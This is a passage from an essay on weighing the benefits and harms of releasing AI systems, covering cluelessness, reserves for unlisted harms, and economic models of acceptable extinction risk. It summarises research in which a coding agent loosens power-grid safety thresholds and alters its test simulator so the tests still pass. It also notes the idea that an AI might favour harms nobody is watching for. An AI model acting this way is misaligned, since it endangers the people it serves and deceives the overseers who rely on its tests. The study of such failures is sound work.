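Ordinary decisions can have effects like this because small changes in people's days alter which children they conceive. The health adviser would send many people to a doctor when they would otherwise have been somewhere else. Some couples would then conceive a different child, and one of that child's descendants might start a war or prevent one. Next to effects of that size, 600 lives a year could be trivial, and the company can't tell whether the effects would be good or bad. Lenman concluded that consequentialism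 can't guide action. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the problem is just as bad for other plausible moral theories, since they all give consequences some weight.

The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel. For example, releasing the adviser might lead to a tyrant's birth, but withholding it is equally likely to do so. Pr(*O*|*a*) and Pr(*O*|*b*) in the net-value formula are then equal for each of these remote outcomes, so the outcomes don't affect the difference in value between the options.

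Unknown effects cancel out only in expected value. Suppose a decision has 10,000 independent unknown effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their expected total is zero, but the actual total will typically be around 100 above or below zero. Someone who thinks rightness depends on what actually happens therefore remains clueless about whether the decision is right. A developer who goes by what a careful person would predict can ignore these effects, as long as good and bad ones really are equally likely.

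In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts this reasoning in what she calls simple cases, where the decider has no more reason to expect a distant effect from one option than from another. She thinks the harder cases are complex ones, where the decider has specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. The health adviser might free doctors to treat sicker patients for decades, or it might persuade governments to train fewer doctors. A company that assumed these effects cancel out would be claiming, without evidence, that they are equally large.

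*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The boundary may well be blurred, but a developer can still ask whether there is a specific reason to expect an effect in one direction. If there is, the effect belongs on the list, even if its size is very uncertain. This doesn't solve the complex cases, because the company may still be unable to say whether the effect on doctors' training is worth ten lives or ten thousand.

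### Why omissions need not be random

The cancelling argument is weaker for unlisted effects in the next few years. Companies search harder for benefits than for harms because benefits sell the product, so the effects they miss probably do more harm than good. This is Merton's point about wanting a result too much. Criminals also look for uses a developer forgot to guard against. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an AI system with goals of its own might prefer harmful actions that people had not yet imagined, since nobody would be watching for them.

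Tuning a product can worsen the side effects its company doesn't count, even if nobody is biased or malicious. Suppose the health adviser's company counts only deaths, and spends its year of work cutting the deaths that the adviser causes from 300 to 100. The easiest way is to have the adviser tell more people to see a doctor. If this sends one extra user in twenty to a doctor each year, surgeries will have to find 500,000 more appointments. Because the company doesn't count crowding, it would see only the fall in deaths.

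Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about this kind of omission. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The machine then changes the world to score as highly as possible on that objective. They make these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous, and rises whenever any one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
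- The machine's objective behaves in the same way for the attributes that it mentions.
- Resources are limited and every attribute uses some of them, so at the limit, more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't go.
- The machine keeps improving its score until it reaches the maximum, or without end if there is no maximum.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the resources this frees to raise something on its list.

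An incomplete objective can still help at first. One of their examples is a recommender system whose value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the squares of these four numbers at or below 100, so the best total is 20, with each at 5. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of about 18.8. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality could raise the total to 20, but it would then continue until diversity and well-being reached zero and the total fell to about 14.1.

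The second theorem covers unlimited losses. For any level of utility, however low, the machine will eventually reduce the person's utility to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind described if and only if a further condition is met: for any utility level, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. In effect, no attribute can grow without limit while the person's utility stays above a fixed level.

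A small example shows why this condition matters. Let *x* be a listed good and *y* an omitted one, both starting at 0, with total utility *x* + *y*. Suppose the limit on resources is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Then *x* can never exceed about 0.69, however far *y* falls. If the floor for *y* is −100, the machine will lower *y* to −100 to gain the last fraction of *x*, and total utility will be about −99.3. If the limit is instead *x* + *y* ≤ 0, the machine still lowers *y* to its floor, but *x* rises by the same amount and the total stays at 0. The person loses heavily only when further gains in the listed good require giving up more and more of the omitted one.

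The theorem is a warning to teams that keep tuning a product to a fixed list. It doesn't show that a short list leads to disaster when a developer is only choosing between four options, because that developer isn't optimising without end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, at least in theory, a person can benefit from the machine by regularly revising its objective, which is a reason to revisit the list after each round of tuning.

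Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a similar warning, using a different argument, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it rewards a machine for outcomes, whatever actions it took to get them. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They point out that a designer can usually fix such a failure after finding it, but can't list all of them in advance.

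Their main theorem concerns how much a designer would have to tell the machine to keep it safe. In the simplest version, a fraction *q* of all outcomes is safe, the machine can bring about any given outcome with probability *p*, and the designer wants a safe result with probability at least *v*:

Bits of information needed ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

With *q* = 0.01, *v* = 0.5 and *p* equal to one in a million, the bracket is about 2.3 and the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for their coding agent because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

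It also depends on how much the machine can infer from one outcome about another. The main theorem assumes that it can infer nothing. A second version lets it generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. People generalise more broadly than that. Someone who knows that it is bad to poison a patient doesn't need to be taught separately that it is bad to poison a town. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising is unlikely to solve the problem, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

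As remedies, they propose continually updating the objective or limiting the machine's capabilities. They prove that, under mild conditions, some objective containing very little information can still do some good if the machine pursues it weakly enough. Both theorems are about machines that pursue a fixed objective very hard, so they apply more to an agent that runs a power grid than to a health adviser that answers questions.

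### Penalising side effects in general

Some researchers have tried to avoid having to list side effects by training a system to leave the world mostly as it was. A simple version penalises irreversible actions, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. In such a task, the penalty is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

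One method rewards a system for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses the reward for every future task that involves the vase. On its own, this reward would also give the robot a reason to interfere with people. If someone is eating, for example, the robot could preserve future tasks that involve the food by taking it away. The method therefore compares the robot's results with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the robot had followed a default course such as doing nothing. The robot gets no reward for preserving tasks that would have become impossible under the baseline.

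The comparison has to run from the start of the task. Suppose the robot opens the door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the baseline restarts at every step, then once the door is open the baseline includes the broken vase, and the robot has no reason to close the door.

In small simulated grid worlds, the method avoided both side effects and interference, and did better than a penalty on irreversible actions. But Krakovna and colleagues assume somebody supplies the baseline, which is often the hard part. The method also needs a model of the world that includes the harm. It can't help with emotional reliance, for example, unless the system can represent a lonely user's life and what the user might later want to do.

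Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another approach, in which users report side effects after release and the system learns to avoid them. The designer sets how much task performance the system may give up to avoid these effects. They say this approach is unsuitable for safety-critical harms because the assigned task still comes first. With either approach, developers still need to allow for harms nobody has listed when they decide whether to release a product.

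### Setting aside a reserve

The simplest allowance is a reserve, an amount the developer subtracts from the expected net benefit to cover unlisted harm. If *r* is the probability of a serious unlisted harm and *H* is its size, the reserve is *r* × *H*. The health adviser's expected net benefit is 600 lives saved a year. If there is a 6% chance of an unlisted harm that kills 10,000 people a year, the reserve is 0.06 × 10,000 = 600 lives a year, which cancels the whole benefit.

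| Deaths a year from the unlisted harm | Probability that cancels the net gain of 600 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% |

Nobody can observe *r* or *H*, so the company could choose whatever numbers give the answer it wants, which is a serious problem. The table is still useful because the company only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 6%, and past launches can inform that judgment. If two out of a hundred comparable products had caused an unlisted harm of this size, the reserve would be 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 lives, and the adviser would still have a net benefit of 400 lives. To make such comparisons possible, developers would have to keep their original lists and record what they had missed.

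The reserve also depends on how long the harm lasts. An unlisted harm that caused 10,000 deaths a year would kill one user in 1,000, which is 33 times the harm from false reassurance. If the company noticed within three months and withdrew the adviser, the unlisted harm would have caused 2,500 deaths, while the listed effects would have saved a net 150 lives. The probability of such a harm needed to cancel the first year's expected gain would then rise from 6% to about 20%. The company could not withdraw the adviser in time to limit a harm that takes ten years to appear, such as a slow loss of skill among doctors.

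Every option needs its own reserve. Never releasing the adviser might also have bad effects that nobody has thought of, and releasing it might have good ones. The reserve should be larger for an option that reaches more people, is harder to reverse or differs more from anything tried before.

### Estimating how often new kinds of harm appear

A company with a record of incidents can replace part of this guesswork with a statistical estimate. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The company counts its incidents, *N*, and the types of incident that have occurred exactly once, *n*₁. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is *n*₁/*N*. If 1,000 incidents include 50 types that occurred only once, the estimate is 5%.

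We can see why by imagining that one of the 1,000 incidents, picked at random, hasn't happened yet. Its type would be new if none of the other 999 shared it, which is true of exactly 50 incidents. The next real incident has nearly the same chance of being a new type, provided that it comes from the same mix as the earlier ones.

That condition is hard to meet in AI, because a new model or a new group of users can change the mix of side effects. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the types. Splitting "privacy" into ten kinds of leak could produce several more types that appear only once, even if nothing else changed. Incident records also miss many gradual harms, so the estimate covers only the kinds of event that get reported.

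The 5% applies to each incident. If the adviser has 40 incidents in a year, the chance that at least one is of a type not seen in the first 1,000 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The method doesn't measure severity, so the new type could be anything from answers in the wrong language to advice that kills thousands of people. The company therefore can't use 5% as the *r* in its reserve, which is the chance of a *serious* unlisted harm. It can, however, use a rising estimate as a sign that its list is becoming less complete.

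### Writing scenarios and estimating their cost

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that only God knows about. They propose to shrink the last group by imagining more of the events in it. One team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with estimates for events that have happened, publish the combined results, and commission another scenario.

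The model for this comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a wind from the south-west. Although no such attack had occurred, the details gave the insurers something definite to price, which the phrase "a terrorist attack" alone would not have done.

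The expected yearly loss from a scenario is its yearly rate multiplied by its average severity. Suppose someone at the health adviser's company imagines a new infectious disease that starts with symptoms like a cold, and the adviser tells infected people that they are fine to go to work. If the underwriters expect this once in 40 years, with 2,000 extra deaths each time, the expected loss is 50 deaths a year. An analyst with a 0.3 probability of thinking of this scenario unprompted would underestimate the loss by an average of 0.7 × 50, or 35 deaths a year.

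Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is the best part of the proposal. Someone who has spent a month on a story about the end of the world may be a poor judge of how likely it is. The underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. But the model mostly assumes that they are good at this, and measures the errors of analysts who don't speculate against the underwriters' estimates. Its finding that speculation improves risk estimates therefore follows partly from its assumptions. With no real catastrophe to check against, the underwriters could all be wrong in the same direction.

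A company that used the process would also have to avoid double counting. Each new scenario adds to the expected harm, so a team could make any product look worse by writing twenty versions of one disaster. The company would need to merge overlapping scenarios, and also write scenarios for unexpected benefits and for the option of never releasing the product. The model is designed to cover only sudden catastrophes, not gradual changes, so it would probably have missed the growth of emotional reliance on chatbots.

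Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate leaves out events nobody manages to imagine, and add that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what they have missed. The company therefore still needs a reserve for unimagined harms after the exercise. Subtracting 50 deaths a year for the infectious disease leaves the adviser with an expected net gain of 550 lives a year, which a 5.5% chance of an unimagined harm causing 10,000 deaths a year would cancel.

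## Adding expected benefits and harms into one balance

The health adviser's figures are easy to add because both are numbers of deaths. Most lists of side effects also include harms such as anxiety, wasted appointments and stolen records, and a company can't add these to deaths until it has put everything in one unit. The usual choices are life-years, money and welfare. Every conversion depends on a judgement about value, and sometimes a different judgement would change whether the company should release the product.

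### Choosing a unit

Counting deaths treats them all as equally bad, while counting life-years gives more weight to the deaths of people who had longer to live. Suppose the 900 people the adviser saves each year are mostly old and will live another 10 years on average, while the 300 it kills are younger and would have lived another 40. The adviser then adds 900 × 10 = 9,000 life-years and removes 300 × 40 = 12,000, so it saves a net 600 lives but loses a net 3,000 life-years. A company that reports only one of these totals has taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on whether a young person's death is worse than an old person's.

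A quality-adjusted life-year also accounts for illness. A year in full health has a weight of 1, and a year in worse health has a lower weight. Researchers often find these weights by asking people how much time they would give up to be well. Someone who values nine months of full health as much as a year with an illness gives that year a weight of 0.75.

The answers depend on whom researchers ask. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which implies a weight of at least 11/12, or about 0.92. People who made decisions for the patients underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. A company that relied on relatives' answers would probably set the weight too low.

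Economists often put a money value on life by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses a value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, or about $250,000 per life-year.

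Measuring benefits and harms in money makes it easy to include things that already have a price. If the adviser leads to 500,000 unnecessary appointments at $100 each, the cost is $50 million, or 200 life-years at Jones's rate. But the $100 doesn't include any harm to patients who can't get an appointment as a result. People's willingness to pay also depends on their wealth, so a company that used each user's own willingness to pay would give less weight to the lives of its poorer users.

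Welfare means how well people's lives go, regardless of what they could pay. An extra $100 usually adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's, so this unit avoids the bias towards people with money. But nobody can observe welfare directly, so the company has to assume a formula for how it rises with health, income and length of life. The company also has to assume that one person's welfare can be compared with another's.

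### Adding worry to the health adviser's balance

Suppose that each year the adviser makes one user in ten worry for about five weeks over a harmless symptom, and that these people would not otherwise have worried. A million people each worry for a tenth of a year, which makes 100,000 years of worry. To keep age out of the comparison, suppose too that everyone the adviser saves or kills would otherwise have the same 20 years at stake. The net gain of 600 lives is then worth 12,000 life-years. Write *w* for the share of a year's value that someone loses by spending it worried:

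Net benefit in life-years = 12,000 − 100,000 × *w*

The balance turns negative when *w* exceeds 0.12. The adviser produces a net benefit of 7,000 life-years if worry reduces a year's value by 5%, and a net loss of 8,000 life-years if the reduction is 20%.

Few people have a firm opinion about whether worry reduces a year's value by 5% or 20%, so it helps to express the break-even weight in other ways. With a weight of 12%, one death is as bad as about 1,670 five-week spells of worry. With the same weight and a rate of $250,000 per life-year, avoiding one spell is worth $3,000. If users say they would pay only $200 to avoid it, either 12% is too high or $250,000 is the wrong rate for these users, and the company should find out which.

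The weight can also change which version of the adviser is best. Suppose the year of work that cuts the 300 deaths a year to 100 also raises the number of people who worry to 1.5 million. The yearly net benefit is then 16,000 − 150,000 × *w*, which is higher than the original version's only if *w* is below 0.08. At *w* = 0.10, the original version is worth 2,000 life-years a year and the version with fewer deaths only 1,000.

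Some people deny that any amount of worry can outweigh a death, so they would reject the sum whatever the weight. A consequentialist who accepts aggregation has to choose a weight, and zero is less plausible than 5%.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

Jones uses the same kind of balance for the development of AI as a whole. In his model, AI makes people richer but might kill everyone. The model is useful because he writes out every step in converting the benefits and harms to a common unit, though no single product launch is likely to involve a trade-off this large.

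Consumption is what a person buys and uses in a year. Each year of using advanced AI raises it at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of human extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately and that the survivors then consume *c* forever. "Years" therefore really measure how intensively people use AI. If there are *N* people, and society discounts future welfare at a rate *ρ*, the expected total is:

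Expected welfare = e^(−*δT*) × (*N*/*ρ*) × *u*(*c*)

Here *u*(*c*) is one person's yearly welfare at consumption *c*, and death has a welfare of zero.

We can find the best stopping point by looking at one more year of AI. The cost is a probability *δ* of losing *u*(*c*). The benefit is additional consumption of *g* × *c*, and each unit of it is worth *u*′(*c*), the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption. Since *N* and *ρ* multiply the cost and the benefit equally, they cancel out. Society should continue as long as

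*δ* × *u*(*c*) < *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*)

and stop when the two sides are equal. Dividing both sides by *δ* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives Jones's rule:

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

The quantity *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a life-year is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person a year, so *v* is about 6 today.

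Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year. Let *v* be the value of staying alive, measured in years of consumption, and suppose it starts at 6. One more year of AI then adds 0.10 of a year's consumption, while the expected loss from extinction is 1% of 6, or 0.06. The gain is larger, so society should continue. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10%/1% = 10. If the risk is 2% a year instead, the expected loss in the first year is 0.12, which is more than the gain of 0.10, so society should stop at once.

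How long it takes *v* to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*. When *γ* = 1, which economists call log utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. When *γ* = 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. With today's consumption set at 1, the formulas are:

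- For *γ* = 1, *u*(*c*) = 6 + log *c*, and *v*(*c*) is the same. It reaches 10 when log *c* = 4, which means that consumption has risen about 55-fold.
- For *γ* = 2, *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, and *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when *c* = 11/7, or about 1.57.

At 10% growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
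|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones describes the risks of 1% and 2% a year as "completely made up". He chose 10% growth, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. With log utility, the result changes a lot between his two risks. At 1.5% a year, the rule gives 6.7 years of AI and a total risk of about 10%. Above 1.67% (10% divided by 6), it gives none. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk of extinction to within half a percentage point, so a government with log utility can't use the model to decide whether to continue for decades or stop today.

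The rule also gives different results for rich and poor people. With *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a *v* of 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. Her expected loss from a 2% risk is 0.05 of a year's consumption and her gain is 0.10, so she would continue where the average American would stop. In dollars, a year of her life is worth 2.5 × $20,000 = $50,000, about a fifth of the average. Adding up what people would pay is therefore biased, because it gives her life less weight.

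### Why longer lives matter more than higher consumption

With *γ* = 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Unlimited wealth would raise welfare by only a sixth, so the most society should risk for it is one chance in seven, or 14%, because 6/7 of 7 is 6, today's level.

In a second model, Jones adds the growth that would happen without AI. If consumption would rise by 2% a year anyway, the highest risk society should accept for immediate unlimited wealth falls by half, to about 7%.

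In the second model, AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Jones supposes that the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The extinction risk now comes all at once, when people adopt the technology. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
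|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with *γ* = 2, going from 10% growth to unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Extra consumption adds little because welfare in any one year has a ceiling. That ceiling doesn't limit the gain from longer life, which adds whole years of welfare and so, as Jones puts it, is "in the same units" as extinction risk.

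Most of the 29% break-even risk in the table comes from longer life, as a calculation with constant consumption shows. The model discounts future welfare by 1% a year for impatience, after allowing for births, and by another 1% because people die. One unit of welfare a year is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 in total. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 66.7, so the break-even risk from longer life alone is 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%.

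The size of *γ* therefore matters a lot when a product makes people richer and might kill some of them, but it hardly matters for the health adviser, because the adviser's main benefit and main harm are both measured in deaths.

Jones leaves out spending on safety, which could lower the risk, and it may be better to wait until it has. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, and he accepts that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable level of risk.

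### Bostrom's choice between launching now and never

Bostrom counts years of life rather than consumption. In his simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately or never, and only people alive today count. He puts their average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is about 30.

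If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. The average remaining life is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would extend the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

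Bostrom also accounts for improvements in the quality of life. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year before and after the launch, and *L* is life expectancy after a success, the limit becomes 1 − (40 × *q*₀)/(*L* × *q*₁). When *L* is very large, the other terms have little effect on the limit. Doubling the quality of life raises it from 97% to 99% when people gain 1,360 years, but from 33% to 67% when they gain 20.

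Bostrom's main argument is that the baseline already includes about 170,000 deaths a day. He therefore thinks superintelligence is better compared with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than with Russian roulette, where not playing is safe. He is right to count those deaths, but the baseline may also improve. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life to 60 years, the limit would fall only to 96% in the 1,400-year case, but to zero in the 60-year case.

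Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, leaves future generations for later work, and sets aside unusual questions such as whether AI systems could have moral status. He adds that nobody fully controls the timing, that a badly designed pause could do harm, and that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He only starts with the choice between now and never, and the rest of his paper is about how long to wait.

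### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures how well people's lives go for them and mostly ignores what they want. He guesses that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom concedes part of the point. Bostrom says few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although that gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged. They may refuse it even with an extra year of life as a bonus.

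Bostrom's later models allow for this by making each additional year worth less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. If we apply that curvature to total remaining years in the simple model, the value of *L* years is proportional to *L*^0.74. The limit falls from 97% to 93% for a life of 1,400 years, and from 33% to 26% for a life of 60 years.

In a stronger version of the idea, years beyond the first 80 have no value, so 1,400 years would count as 80 and the limit would be 50%. Bostrom considers a similar view, on which living much past about seventy adds little. He replies that people value extra years less in old age mainly because those years now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might prevent. This is a good reply to a cut-off at seventy, but it doesn't show that the thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth,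 and we have no evidence from lives that long.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks for the patient's consent before a risky operation, however good the odds. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that superintelligence should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A consequentialist can accept part of this without treating consent as a separate requirement. If most people would refuse a gamble that raises their life expectancy, their refusal is evidence that life expectancy leaves out something they care about.

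The balance could leave out people's concern for others. Bostrom argues that this concern roughly cancels out among the living, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But many people also care about those who aren't born yet, and nothing in his model offsets that concern.

The model also treats immediate death as the worst possible outcome. Suppose there is an 82% chance of death, a 10% chance of 1,400 good years, and an 8% chance of 1,400 years so miserable that each cancels out a good year. The expected result is (0.10 − 0.08) × 1,400 = 28 good years, which is worse than 40 years without superintelligence, even though the risk of death is well below 97%.

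In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected *share* of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be worthwhile, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. Most people would find this monstrous, partly because they object to adding gains and losses across different people. But even someone who accepts such adding could reasonably doubt a formula that ignores how almost everyone dying would affect the survivors.

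Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers draw. Bostrom states the restriction in his abstract and in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. But the abstract opens by saying, without conditions, that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery. A policymaker could easily remember that comparison without the restriction.

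In online replies to critics, Bostrom said he would not argue that this view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out the parts separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but governments do spend money on storing nuclear waste safely for centuries, whereas a view on which extinction matters only because it kills the present generation gives future people no weight.

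### Counting future people

Counting future people in Bostrom's model can greatly lower the limit on *x*. Let *F* be the expected life-years of future people for each person alive today, and suppose that *F* is the same with or without superintelligence unless everyone dies. If the population stays the same size, *F* is roughly the number of years humanity will last. Launching is then better when (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*, so *x* must be below 1,360/(1,400 + *F*).

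| Future life-years per living person (*F*) | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |

Counting future people doesn't always lower the limit, because superintelligence might improve their lives too. Jones gives a simple case in which the same number of people are born every year and future years count fully. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan, total welfare doubles and the break-even risk is 50%, no matter how many generations there are.

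He finds a larger effect when he gives more weight to the future in his main model. With *γ* = 2 and unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Part of the rise to 91% occurs because he holds the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster forever when fewer people die. The 50% from his simpler case doesn't depend on this assumption. In both cases, someone who cares about future people needs to know whether AI would lengthen their lives before deciding how much risk to accept.

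In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept so that consumption could grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. They discount future welfare by 3% a year. The planner accepts a risk of up to 45% with log utility, but only 0.28% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic.

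In Growiec and Prettner's model, future people affect the result through the discount rate. If the population grows by 1% a year and the planner adds up everyone's welfare, a discount rate of 3% becomes 2%. Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient population accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their figures show this clearly only for log utility. When the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable risk rises from 45% to 88% with log utility, but falls from 0.28% to 0.08% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5.

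The two results differ because log utility has no ceiling. The welfare gap between a fast-growing world and a slow-growing one keeps widening, so caring more about the distant future makes the gamble more attractive. With a coefficient of 1.5, utility has a ceiling, and even the slow-growing world eventually gets close to it. People in the distant future then have little to gain from faster growth, but they would still lose everything if humanity went extinct.

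The figure of 0.28% also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to a minimum at which life is worth no more than death. Working backwards from their results, today's consumption must be about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or over $17 million at Jones's $40,000 a year. Jones's figure, which comes from estimates of the value of a life, is 6. If we keep the rest of their model and raise the minimum until a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption, the acceptable risks change considerably:

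| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Growiec and Prettner | Same model with *v* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher risk aversion still lowers the acceptable risk, but the claim that a realistic planner would refuse almost any risk no longer holds. Much of that caution comes from the value given to life today, which is not compared with what people actually pay to avoid risk.

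Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. An economy growing by 30% a year grows eightfold in about seven years, so this sacrifice is like being seven years behind, which makes it less strange than it sounds. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be true, but their calculation gives the value of removing the risk entirely and doesn't show how much risk a given amount of spending would remove.

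### Using the break-even figures

Suppose a developer believes an AI system carries a 10% risk of extinction. Whether launching it is worthwhile depends on the model and its assumptions. In Bostrom's model, it is worthwhile with either 1,400 or 60 years of life. In Jones's second model with *γ* = 2, it is worthwhile if AI halves the death rate but not if AI only makes people richer. In Growiec and Prettner's model with a coefficient of 1.5, it is not worthwhile at their value of a life-year, but it is at Jones's value.

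A developer therefore can't settle whether to launch by using models like these, but can use them to find which assumption the answer depends on and then investigate it. Evidence that AI would lengthen lives by decades should change the decision far more than a better forecast of economic growth. A disagreement about whether future people count may need an ethical argument, since more data won't resolve it.

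The health adviser's company can use its break-even weight of 12% in the same way. If careful surveys place the harm from worry between 2% and 5% of a year's value, the adviser has a net benefit throughout that range, and the company doesn't need a more exact figure. If the range is 5% to 20%, the company should study the worry further or find a way to reduce it before relying on the total.

The company should be suspicious of a balance that gives a single total with no break-even figures or uses a different unit for each option. It should also choose the unit before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch could report 600 lives saved if the people saved are old, but life-years if they are young.

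## Asking who bears the harm

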